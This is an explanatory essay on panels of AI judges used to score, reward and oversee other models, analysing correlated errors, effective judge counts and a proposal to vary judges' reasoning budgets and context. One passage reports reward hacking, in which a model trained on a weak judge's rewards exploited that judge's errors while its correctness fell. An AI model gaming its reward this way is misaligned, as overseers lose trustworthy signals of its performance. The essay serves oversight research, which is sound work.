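# Varying the reasoning budget and context of AI judges to make their disagreements informative

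## AI judges, shared blind spots and the proposal to vary their limits

An AI judge is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that scores, compares or labels the output of another AI system. Whoever runs it writes a prompt containing the material to assess and the criteria, and the model returns a verdict, such as a mark out of ten, a choice between two answers, or a label like "correct" or "unsafe". *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a study of the practice, breaks the job down by whether the judge looks at one item, a pair or a whole list, whether it has a reference answer, and whether it returns an explanation or suggestions for improvement along with the verdict. A panel, which some researchers call a jury, consists of several judges that assess the same items and a rule for combining their verdicts, usually a majority vote or an average.

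AI judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and on many tasks they reach similar verdicts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result by Zheng, in which strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. But it also notes that agreement with people varies with the task and the raters' expertise, and that in one experiment two small judges gave highly repeatable marks that tracked human marks only weakly.

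### Scores, rewards and oversight

The most familiar use of AI judges is scoring benchmarks. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test but not medical advice. OpenAI's *HealthBench* gives a model conversations, such as one in which a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks each answer against criteria specific to that conversation. The whole test has more than 48,000 criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. AI judges are now common in this field, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies that use them.

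Judges also supply rewards in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. When an AI judge supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), or AI feedback for short. Often the judge marks a response on each criterion separately, and a program combines the marks into a single number. A small model can serve as the judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with rewards from a judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the trained model's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. With a judge built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.594.

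In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they expect more of this, with current AI systems providing the rewards for training the next generation. Many tasks have a part that no program can check. For example, a coding agent should write maintainable code, and passing the tests does not prove that it did. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (word fragments that models read and write), which nobody can read quickly enough to keep training going.

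The third use is helping people oversee work they cannot check themselves. The *Cognitive Science* agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding desired behaviour that people cannot judge efficiently. The usual approach is to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Experimenters deliberately choose a judge weaker than the debaters to test whether a supervisor can still get the right answer when the system it supervises is more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that a judge who accepts a wrong answer during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right one only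 withholds a reward.

### A unanimous mistake

In an invented example, a shop is testing two versions of a customer service assistant. The shop's returns policy says that customers cannot return goods bought in a sale, but adds further down that this exclusion does not cover faulty goods. A customer writes that a kettle bought in the sale three weeks ago leaks. The first assistant replies in four tidy paragraphs with a heading, quotes the rule about sale goods, apologises and refuses the return. The second replies in one line, correctly, that the customer can return the kettle because it is faulty. The shop asks five AI judges which reply is better, and all five choose the first.

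*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports guidance from Google that judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score the output of related models more highly. Judges may also have trouble with exceptions to a rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a different type of automated judge, whose vendor warns that it may read scope and negation too literally. The language models were explicitly told to pay attention to both, but they still repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Literal reading could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the labels or habits from similar training data, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

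The five judges' unanimous vote on the kettle is weak evidence because they share the same flaws. Each favors the longer reply and stops at the first rule that fits, so the fifth vote adds nothing to the first. If the judges made mistakes independently, each on one item in five, all five would be wrong together on only about one item in 3,000 (0.2 to the fifth power is 0.00032). The kettle belongs to a shared blind spot, a kind of item on which all or most of the judges in a panel give the same wrong verdict. If the shop doubts the result and adds four more judges of the same kind, it will get the same wrong verdict by nine votes to none and be more confident in it.

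A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, makes the limit exact. Suppose a panel has $K$ judges, each wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the items, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. The share of wrong votes differs from item to item, and its variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\rho\right].$$

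If $\rho = 0$, this variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The share of wrong votes then becomes nearly the same for every item, and if that share is below half, the majority is nearly always right. If $\rho$ is positive, the variance never falls below $\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so most votes can still be wrong on some items however many judges vote. With an illustrative error rate of 20% and correlation of 0.4, the variance is 0.16 for one judge, 0.083 for five, 0.075 for nine and 0.064 for an infinite panel. The first five judges therefore achieve most of the possible reduction.

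The same thing happens in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper behind the DeepMind post, trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but took the reward from a weaker AI judge that never saw those answers. They sampled the judge eight times for each solution and averaged the votes. Averaging reduces chance variation between readings, but it cannot remove an error that the judge makes on every reading, and the trained model found such errors. In the runs without a debate opponent, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward instead of doing the task.

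Eight samples of one model are an extreme case of similar judges. Panels of models from different companies do somewhat better, but less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) put nine models from seven families on one panel, and 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### Different limits for different judges

People on a panel differ in how much time they have, how much they remember and how able they are. The proposal is to deliberately build three kinds of similar differences into a panel of AI judges and use the resulting disagreements.

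A judge's *reasoning budget* is the amount of intermediate reasoning it is allowed to write, or actually writes, before giving a verdict. The operator can cap this reasoning at a number of tokens or choose an effort setting such as low or high. In the kettle case, a judge with almost no budget has to rely on how the two replies look, while one with a large budget can work through the policy clause by clause and may find the exception.

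*Context access* means which parts of the relevant material a judge sees, or can still consult when it answers. One judge might have the full returns policy, another only an extract, and a third might read the policy once and then have to answer from its own notes.

*Capacity* is what a model can do with its full budget and full context. It depends largely on the model's size and training, so varying it generally means using a different model. An operator can vary budget and context without changing models.

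Oversight researchers already weaken judges in all three ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes some experiments that withhold from the judge information that the debaters have, and others that prevent the judge from reasoning in writing. Its own study uses less capable models as judges. In these experiments, the handicap stands in for the gap between a supervisor and a stronger system. The proposal instead combines judges with different handicaps in one panel and looks at the pattern of their votes.

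An operator could give every judge the best model, the whole file and unlimited reasoning. The argument for deliberately weakening some judges instead is that the pattern of votes may carry information that no single verdict does. If the judges with small budgets all choose the long reply and the judge with a large budget chooses the short one, the operator learns that first impressions and closer reading lead to different verdicts on this item, and can send it to a person. Agreement would also be more informative, because a single shortcut is a less likely explanation when the judges work under substantially different limits.

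The proposal faces two obvious objections. First, a judge with less reasoning or context may just be a worse judge. Its dissent can correct the best judge only if it is sometimes right where the best judge is wrong. Second, one model run at three reasoning budgets has still been trained only once. If the preference for long, tidy answers comes from that training, more reasoning may only produce a longer defence of the same choice. The errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* persisted even at high effort, which suggests that this is a real concern. Using different models avoids this problem only to the extent that their preferences differ.

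### The questions about human raters

The motive for the proposal comes from research on people. UK AISI's August 2025 agenda lists work that the Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, aims to support. One part of the agenda concerns systematic human error. Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of their outputs, and human raters have limited attention, idiosyncratic assumptions, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. When raters consistently err in the same direction, training passes the error on to the model.

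The agenda describes a model that produces text, code or actions whose quality is in principle knowable, even if nobody can see it immediately. One or more people say which outputs they prefer, perhaps with a level of confidence and perhaps with help from other AI systems, and developers use those preferences to train the model. The problem is how to get outputs that are good, and not merely ones the raters like, when the model knows more about the task than they do.

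Several of the agenda's more specific questions bear directly on panels. One is whether pooling the judgments of many raters, with more weight on confident ones, improves the result. Another is whether raters do better if they discuss their preferences first. A third is whether more time to reflect helps or hurts overall, given that slower rating produces less training data. A fourth is whether people can learn how long to spend on a choice. Ideally they would decide quickly on very easy and very hard items and save their time for those in between.

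All of this is about human raters. Giving AI judges different budgets, contexts or capacities extends the agenda's questions from people to models, a step UK AISI does not propose. Time to reflect looks a lot like a reasoning budget. Limited attention is a looser match for limited context access, because a person with limited attention has the whole document but fails to take it in, while a judge with limited context access may never have received the whole document. Whether a token limit affects a model the way a deadline affects a person is an empirical question.

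The reasoning behind pooling human judgments also applies to AI judges. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist on UK AISI's alignment team, proposed juries of human judges for debates between AI systems, because debaters can steer their arguments towards a single judge's blind spots. Voudouris argued that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that pooling votes can amplify a bias the jurors share.

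### Two aims

Disagreements in a varied panel can be useful in two ways. They can be *informative*, meaning that they help predict the right verdict, or at least the items on which the best judge is wrong. They can also be *realistic*, meaning that they match human disagreements in their amount, the items they fall on and the kinds of error behind them, so that the panel can stand in for human raters.

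Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction for human labels in *AltRA-Test*. They note that most projects collect several people's labels to find the signal the raters share, while others study the disagreement itself. Their test for replacing a human rater with an AI judge serves the first purpose. It repeatedly draws a small group of human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label, and checks that agreement within the group does not drop by more than a small margin. AI judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings, and in many of those passes the judge raised agreement above the human level. This helps if the goal is a clean label, but a judge that agrees with the raters more than they agree with each other imitates a rater poorly. The paper therefore proposes separate variants of the test for studies where the raters' different perspectives matter.

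Realism matters most when researchers use AI judges to test an oversight scheme meant for people. Carro and colleagues ran debates before human and AI judges, with 507 human participants across their experiments. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With AI judges, it clearly helped some models and clearly hurt others, and using seven AI judges instead of three made no significant difference. Someone who tested the scheme only on AI judges could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about people.

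A panel could meet either aim without the other. A small model that misreads double negatives in a way no person would might still be useful if it reliably disagrees with a larger model on the items where the larger model has misread the question. Conversely, if most shoppers and shop staff also believe that nobody can return sale goods, a realistic panel should vote by a large majority to refuse the kettle. That result would suit a researcher who wants to know how human raters would have voted, but it wouldn't help a shop find out which assistant is correct.

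## How far AI judges share their errors

The usual argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of them right, by majority vote. Suppose every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (comparing odd sizes, which avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer, which almost certainly comes up more than half the time in a long run of tosses. Nine such judges, each right 68% of the time, would reach the right verdict about 87% of the time.

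AI judges on a panel usually answer separately and never see each other's votes, but their errors can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that anything influencing several voters at once, such as the same evidence, the same concepts, or a hot and noisy room, will correlate their errors even if the voters never interact. AI judges share such influences because they read the same item under the same instructions and learned from overlapping text.

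The entry also gives a version of the theorem that allows for such influences. Each item comes with circumstances that may help or mislead the voters, and the votes are independent only once those circumstances are fixed. When the circumstances mislead, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Even a very large group is therefore right only on the items where the circumstances help and on half of those where they neither help nor mislead. In the kettle example, the long tidy reply and the buried exception are misleading circumstances.

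### Counting effective judges

The phi coefficient measures how far two judges share their errors. If the judges are wrong on shares $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ of the items, then

$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_2)}}.$$

The coefficient $\phi$ is the same correlation as $\rho$ in the earlier variance formula, measured for a single pair of judges. If two judges are each wrong on 320 of 1,000 items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 102 items. At $\phi = 0.391$, the average that Kohli measured on one dataset, both will be wrong on about 187. The chance that one judge is wrong therefore rises from 32% to 59% when the other is wrong.

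A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, converts the average phi over all pairs of judges, $\bar\phi$, into an effective number of judges. For a panel of $k$ judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives $n_{\text{eff}}$ by finding the number of independent judges, $n$, whose share of wrong votes would have the same variance as that of the correlated judges. For independent judges, this variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n$. Setting it equal to the earlier formula for correlated judges and solving for $n$ gives $n_{\text{eff}}$.

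Nine judges with an average phi ($\bar\phi$) of 0.391 are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent judges. At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent ones and a hundred to 2.52. No panel, however large, can exceed $1/\bar\phi$, which is 2.56.

What this does to accuracy follows from an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which treats the number of right votes as following a bell curve:

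$$P(\text{majority right}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right),$$

where $p$ is each judge's accuracy and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $p = 0.68$ and 2.18 effective judges this gives 72%, against the 87% that nine independent judges would reach. It is a rough tool for panels this small, and it assumes two possible answers.

### Nine judges on four tasks

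Kohli's panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tasks were natural language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks which of two hypotheses better explains how one situation led to another. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of these datasets, split equally among items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Each item has 100 human labels, and Kohli used the most common one as the gold label. The fourth task used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two responses and the correct choice is not decided by a vote among human labelers.

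Kohli simulated independent judges to find out how well they would have done. The inference items fell into three difficulty levels according to how much people disagreed about them. At each level, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label for each correct answer. The simulation then drew nine votes per item independently from those frequencies, and repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated judges therefore match the real ones in their accuracy, their most common mistakes and their trouble with disputed items, but their errors are otherwise independent.

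| Task | Average phi | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

(The simulated figure for MNLI is higher than the 87% above partly because the task has three labels. Independent judges split their wrong votes between two wrong answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes.)

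Shared difficulty explains little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among MNLI items of similar difficulty, the average phi fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement, so an item that people find easy and all language models find hard counts as easy. Some of the correlation left unexplained may therefore reflect difficulty specific to models. This hardly matters to someone running a panel, because the judges still tend to get those items wrong together.

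The comparison with the best single judge is biased in that judge's favour, because Kohli used the gold labels to identify it on the same items. Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench. An operator without gold labels would have to guess which judge to trust. On MNLI, the panel was roughly four points more accurate than its average member, which was right on about 68% of the items. Kohli notes that earlier work favourable to panels compared them with their average member, so the two results are compatible.

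The judges' shared errors show most clearly in their unanimous verdicts. For questions with two answers, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the chance that a unanimous panel of $K$ independent members is right as $1/(1+(q/p)^K)$, where $p$ is the chance that each member is right and $q = 1-p$. If nine members were each right 68% of the time, about one in 900 of their unanimous votes would be wrong. Kohli's estimate for independent judges on MNLI, which has three labels, is even lower, at about 0.02%. The real panel was wrong in 29 of its 319 unanimous verdicts, or 9%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same label, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of those 51 cases, the mistake was to answer "contradiction", the rarest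 of the three gold labels. Agreement was still somewhat informative, because accuracy fell to 63.1% on the items where at least one judge dissented.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap to the simulated panel. The Dawid–Skene method infers each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes alone, while accuracy weighting uses gold labels to give more accurate judges more weight. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any task. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli did not test methods that directly model the shared causes of error.

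Using judges from different companies didn't reduce shared errors much either. On MNLI, the average phi was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the highest phi was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, perhaps because more capable models make more similar mistakes. Removing one judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine possible cases.

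*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated Kohli's measurement on the same three inference datasets with 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The effective numbers were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, all lower than Kohli obtained from nine models. By the Kish formula, these correspond to average correlations of about 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48. Some of the rise in correlation may come from the panel's make-up, since it contained up to five models from one company. On a different task, labelling online comments as toxic or not, another 32-judge panel had an effective number of 1.68.

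### Rewording, temperature and reasoning

If the judges shared errors only because of one prompt, a different prompt should make their errors less alike. Kohli reran the whole panel on the MNLI items with the question reworded, and again with the labels listed in reverse order. The effective number went from 2.18 to 2.17 with the reworded question and 2.15 with the reversed labels. It was also 2.17 when the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, was raised from 0 to 0.5.

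Randomness helps even less when the panel is one model sampled repeatedly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled individual judges several times at temperature 0.7 on deliberately tricky comparisons. The errors of repeated samples correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The study also supports correcting for correlation. Predictions of panel accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 8 points on these comparisons, while those that used the measured correlation were off by less than 1.

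Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought) was the only change to the instructions that made a clear difference, and it made the results worse. The average phi rose to 0.456, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. On open-ended questions, repeated samples of a model produced only 43% to 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning as without it. But those samples came from one model at a time, so the result doesn't show that reasoning pushes different models towards the same wrong answer.

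A less worrying possibility is that the models share a stricter reading of the items rather than an error. The people who supplied the gold labels spent a median of 10 to 13 seconds on each item. Models that reason at length may settle on the same stricter reading than someone would at a glance, and all be marked wrong. Kohli's data cannot separate this from real errors of reasoning. Because all nine judges reasoned at once, the experiment also does not show what happens when only some do.

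### Errors and conventions

The same doubt applies to the whole study, because the gold label on the inference tasks is whatever most people chose. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected the 100 labels for each item, and for SNLI and MNLI they picked items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. With 100 labels, the majority changed on 25% of these SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For one item, annotators read about a woman on a bench wearing headphones and judged whether it followed that she was listening to music. Three of the original five thought it did, but 93 of the new 100 thought the description left it open. On another item, about a person gliding under a parachute, people split 50 to 50 over whether the person was "falling to safety", so a judge can be marked wrong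 there even though half the people agree with it.

Much of the shared error may come from items whose correct label is disputed. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third of the dataset, and on 22 no label had the support of half the annotators. The human labels may also explain the confident errors that language models repeated in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. One possible explanation in the paper is that the written criterion clearly supported one answer but the human label departed from it.

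Convention cannot fully explain the shared errors, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. RewardBench had the highest average correlation of the four tasks, 0.440, even though its correct answers aren't decided by a poll.

Tasks with calculable answers show much the same overlap. Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, gave five models 500 everyday calculations, each with one reference answer. The correlation between two models' correctness across questions ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, and the figures include the effect of some questions being harder than others. The scoring also depends partly on conventions. An answer counted as wrong if the last digit differed, and one question, about a puppy's adult weight, has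 its "right" answer only under a particular rule of thumb. Most of the errors, however, were slips in arithmetic or rounding, and the arithmetic slips would be wrong under any convention.

Models sometimes agree on a wrong answer because they share a mistaken convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 advanced science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper counts four of the six as genuine failures and traces each to a convention or heuristic the models shared, such as a modelling assumption that led them all to the same wrong number. Results in medicine look much worse. According to *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed, they were wrong in 13% to 22% of cases on three standard question sets, and in 79% on a set written for experts. An operator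 therefore can't assume that a unanimous vote is as reliable in one subject as in another.

### The comparison with human panels

Kohli also reports an effective number for people, which is about twice as high, at 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Human raters may err more independently because they differ in ability, attention and habits. If so, that would be encouraging for a proposal to build such differences into AI judges.

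The figure can't support that conclusion. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pooled human answers, and drew afresh for the next item. More than 1,600 people contributed to each dataset, so "annotator three" is a different, random person every time. One reader's habits, such as carelessness or always taking statements literally, therefore don't carry over from item to item. The only correlation left comes from some items being more disputed than others. A real panel of ten people might score higher or lower, depending on how much their habits coincide.

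The comparison is also lopsided because the people being simulated set the gold label. The label they chose most often on each item counts as correct, so a human panel can't have a shared blind spot in this data, even if the majority is wrong.

Li and colleagues treated the distribution of human labels as the target, rather than a single right answer. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a good panel should split its votes in roughly those proportions. Their 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels when measured by the error in the panel's vote proportions, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 when measured by how varied the judges' departures from the human distribution were. The effective number depends on what the panel is for, and the figure of about two applies to finding the majority answer.

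### Different prompts for different voters

An easy way to make voters differ is to tell each one to approach the problem differently. Nitarach (2026) tried this in *Model Capability Dominates*, in a mathematics competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. The voters were eight attempts by one model, gpt-oss-120b, at a temperature of 1.0. In the standard setup, all eight received the same instructions to explore, plan and verify step by step. The alternative instructions were to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and recall a standard technique.

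The standard setup averaged 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Two mixtures that kept some standard attempts and gave the rest other strategies scored 40 each, and an equal mixture of all four strategies scored 38. Each mixture ran only once, and all three scores lie within one standard deviation of the standard setup's average, so it is safer to say that diversity made no detectable difference than to describe a steady decline, as Nitarach does.

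Nitarach offers two explanations, one of which is that the added strategies were weaker. When all eight attempts used the same alternative strategy, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. These are also single runs, but none beat the standard average. A weaker strategy reduces the number of correct votes on every problem and helps only where its errors differ from the others'. By the approximation above, if nine judges have an accuracy of 68% and a correlation of 0.39, a change that lowers their average accuracy by three points has to reduce the correlation to about 0.22 for their combined vote to stay as accurate as before.

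The other explanation is that random sampling had already made the errors independent, leaving nothing for the prompts to do. Nitarach supports this with a correlation estimated separately for each problem, which came out negative every time. But it had to. If $v$ of $N$ attempts are right and $\hat p = v/N$, the estimator simplifies to

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1},$$

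whatever the votes were. For eight attempts it is always −0.143, even if the model makes the same mistakes again and again. Yang and colleagues, who did measure the correlation between repeated samples, found it to be high, at least when the models were judging.

Different prompts can help when each adds something. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used two models to check proofs, which is much closer to a judge's job than solving competition problems. Twelve different prompts beat the best single prompt repeated twelve times, while merging all twelve into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Each of the twelve targeted a different kind of fault, so one could catch a fault that another missed. In the competition, the four strategies were different ways of finding the same number, and the three new ones were probably worse than the original.

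## When disagreement between judges carries information

Different prompts can split a panel's votes even when they add nothing useful. The value of a split vote depends on its cause. The main causes are random noise, differences in ability, and differences in what the judges know or how they work.

Noise arises because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same judge may reach different verdicts on two runs. A judge that prefers the long reply about the kettle in six runs out of ten is close to undecided, so such splits roughly measure its confidence. But if the noise affects every item equally, it doesn't show which items the judge finds doubtful. More runs of the same judge would average the noise out, without a second judge.

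Judges may also differ in ability along a single scale, like pupils on an arithmetic test where anyone who solves a hard problem also solves all the easier ones. A disagreement then shows that the item is too hard for the weaker judge but not for the stronger one. It gives no reason to doubt the stronger judge, which is right whenever the two differ.

If the judges have different information or use different methods, the judge that is usually weaker may be right. For example, its context may include a clause about faulty goods that the other judge's lacks, or it may check dates while the other checks tone. Their disagreement can then expose a mistake that the better judge would repeat on every run.

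Real panels mix all three causes, and the votes on one item can't separate them. The pattern of errors over many items can.

### Three judges and a hundred items

Two judges' errors are *nested* if the weaker judge gets wrong every item the stronger one does, plus others. They are *crossing* if each judge is right on some items the other gets wrong. Suppose judges A, B and C each give one of two possible verdicts on 100 items, and make 10, 20 and 30 errors respectively. How informative their disagreements are depends almost entirely on which items each judge gets wrong, and these totals don't show that.

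| | Nested errors | Independent errors (expected) | Disjoint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 80 | 90.2 | 100 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Split votes | 20 | 49 | 60 |
| A's errors among the split votes | 0 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Average phi | 0.65 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Effective judges | 1.3 | 3 | 5.7 |

In the nested case, A is wrong on items 1 to 10, B on items 1 to 20 and C on items 1 to 30. At least two judges are wrong on the first 20 items, so the majority is right on 80 of the 100 items, ten fewer than A alone. The votes split on items 11 to 30, and A is right on all of them. A's errors are all among the 80 unanimous verdicts, so someone who reviewed only the split votes would find none of them. Unanimous verdicts are also slightly less reliable (87.5%) than A's verdicts overall (90%).

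Phi is $(0.10 - 0.10 \times 0.20)/\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.16} = 0.67$ for A and B, 0.51 for A and C, and 0.76 for B and C. The average is about 0.65, which gives 1.3 effective judges by the Kish formula.

If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct majority is the chance that all three judges are right plus the chances that exactly one is wrong, or 0.504 + 0.216 + 0.126 + 0.056 = 0.902. Majority voting therefore gets only 0.2 more items right per 100 than A alone. The split votes are much more useful for finding A's errors. B and C both disagree with A on about 11 items, and A is wrong on 5.6 of them. A person who settled those 11 items correctly would raise A's total from 90 to 95.6, while checking 11 items at random would catch about one error. When all three judges agree, A is wrong only about 1% of the time.

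When judges' errors are disjoint, no two judges are wrong on the same item, so two correct votes outweigh each mistake. Disjoint errors are an extreme case of crossing errors. Under the Kish formula, the panel's effective number of judges is higher than its actual number, because disjoint errors offset each other better than independent errors would.

### How noise makes a panel look more diverse

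The effective number can also rise while a panel gets worse. If each verdict in the nested panel is reversed with a probability of 20%, independently for each judge and item, the judges make about 26, 32 and 38 errors. The random reversals weaken the correlation between the judges' errors, so the average phi falls from 0.65 to 0.16 and the effective number rises from 1.3 to 2.3. But the majority's expected accuracy falls from 80% to about 74%.

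Three fair coins would score even better on this measure, with zero correlation and three effective judges, but each coin and their majority vote would be right only half the time.

Adding noise to a judge's verdicts cannot add information about the items, because anyone who has the original verdicts could reverse some of them at random. This matters when an operator deliberately limits a judge's reasoning budget or context, because a judge with too little of either may guess more often. Its errors would then correlate less with the other judges' errors, and an operator who looked only at the correlation would mistake the guessing for a different point of view.

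### Does the disagreement improve on the best judge?

A better test starts from what the operator would have without the rest of the panel: the best judge's verdict and its confidence. Confidence might be a probability the judge states, or the share of repeated runs in which it gives the same verdict. Disagreement is informative if adding the other judges' votes improves the prediction of the right verdict. In symbols, with $Y$ the right verdict, $V$ the best judge's verdict, $C$ its confidence and $D$ the other votes, the question is whether

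$$P(Y \mid V, C, D) \neq P(Y \mid V, C)$$

on enough items, and by enough, to matter.

The test requires items with gold labels. The operator uses some of them to pick the best judge and fit two models that predict whether that judge is right, one from its confidence alone and one from its confidence and the other judges' votes. The operator then compares the two models' predictions on the remaining items. Fitting and comparing the models on the same items could make a large panel appear informative just because some pattern of votes happened to fit the labels.

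Even before considering confidence, a weaker judge's dissent is a warning only if that judge dissents more often on items the stronger judge gets wrong than on items it gets right. Suppose that on 100 items the stronger judge, A, makes 10 errors and the weaker judge, C, makes 30, and that C is right on four of A's errors. C then shares the other six errors and makes 24 errors on items that A gets right. The two disagree on 28 items, and A is wrong on four of those, or 14%. That is barely above A's overall error rate of 10%, so C's dissent may be of little use as a warning. If C were right on only two of A's errors, A would be wrong on 8% of the disputed items, and C's dissent would be a small reason to trust A more. If the judges' errors were independent, A would be wrong on 21% of the disputed items.

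To be informative, B's dissent must also help predict A's errors once A's confidence is known. Suppose A is unsure on 20 items and wrong on eight of them, and sure on 80 and wrong on two. B dissents on ten of the unsure items, and A is wrong on four of those ten. A is wrong on 40% of its unsure items whether or not B dissents, so B's votes add nothing to A's own doubts. They would seem informative if that 40% were compared only with A's overall error rate of 10%. This is likely to happen when judges differ mainly in ability, because hard items tend to cause both dissent and doubt.

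The nested panel passes a weak form of the test. A split vote there proves that A is right, so an operator planning a review could skip 20 items. But a split vote never gives a reason to change A's verdict, and an operator who sent the split votes to a person would be having them check only items that A had judged correctly.

### Averaged scores

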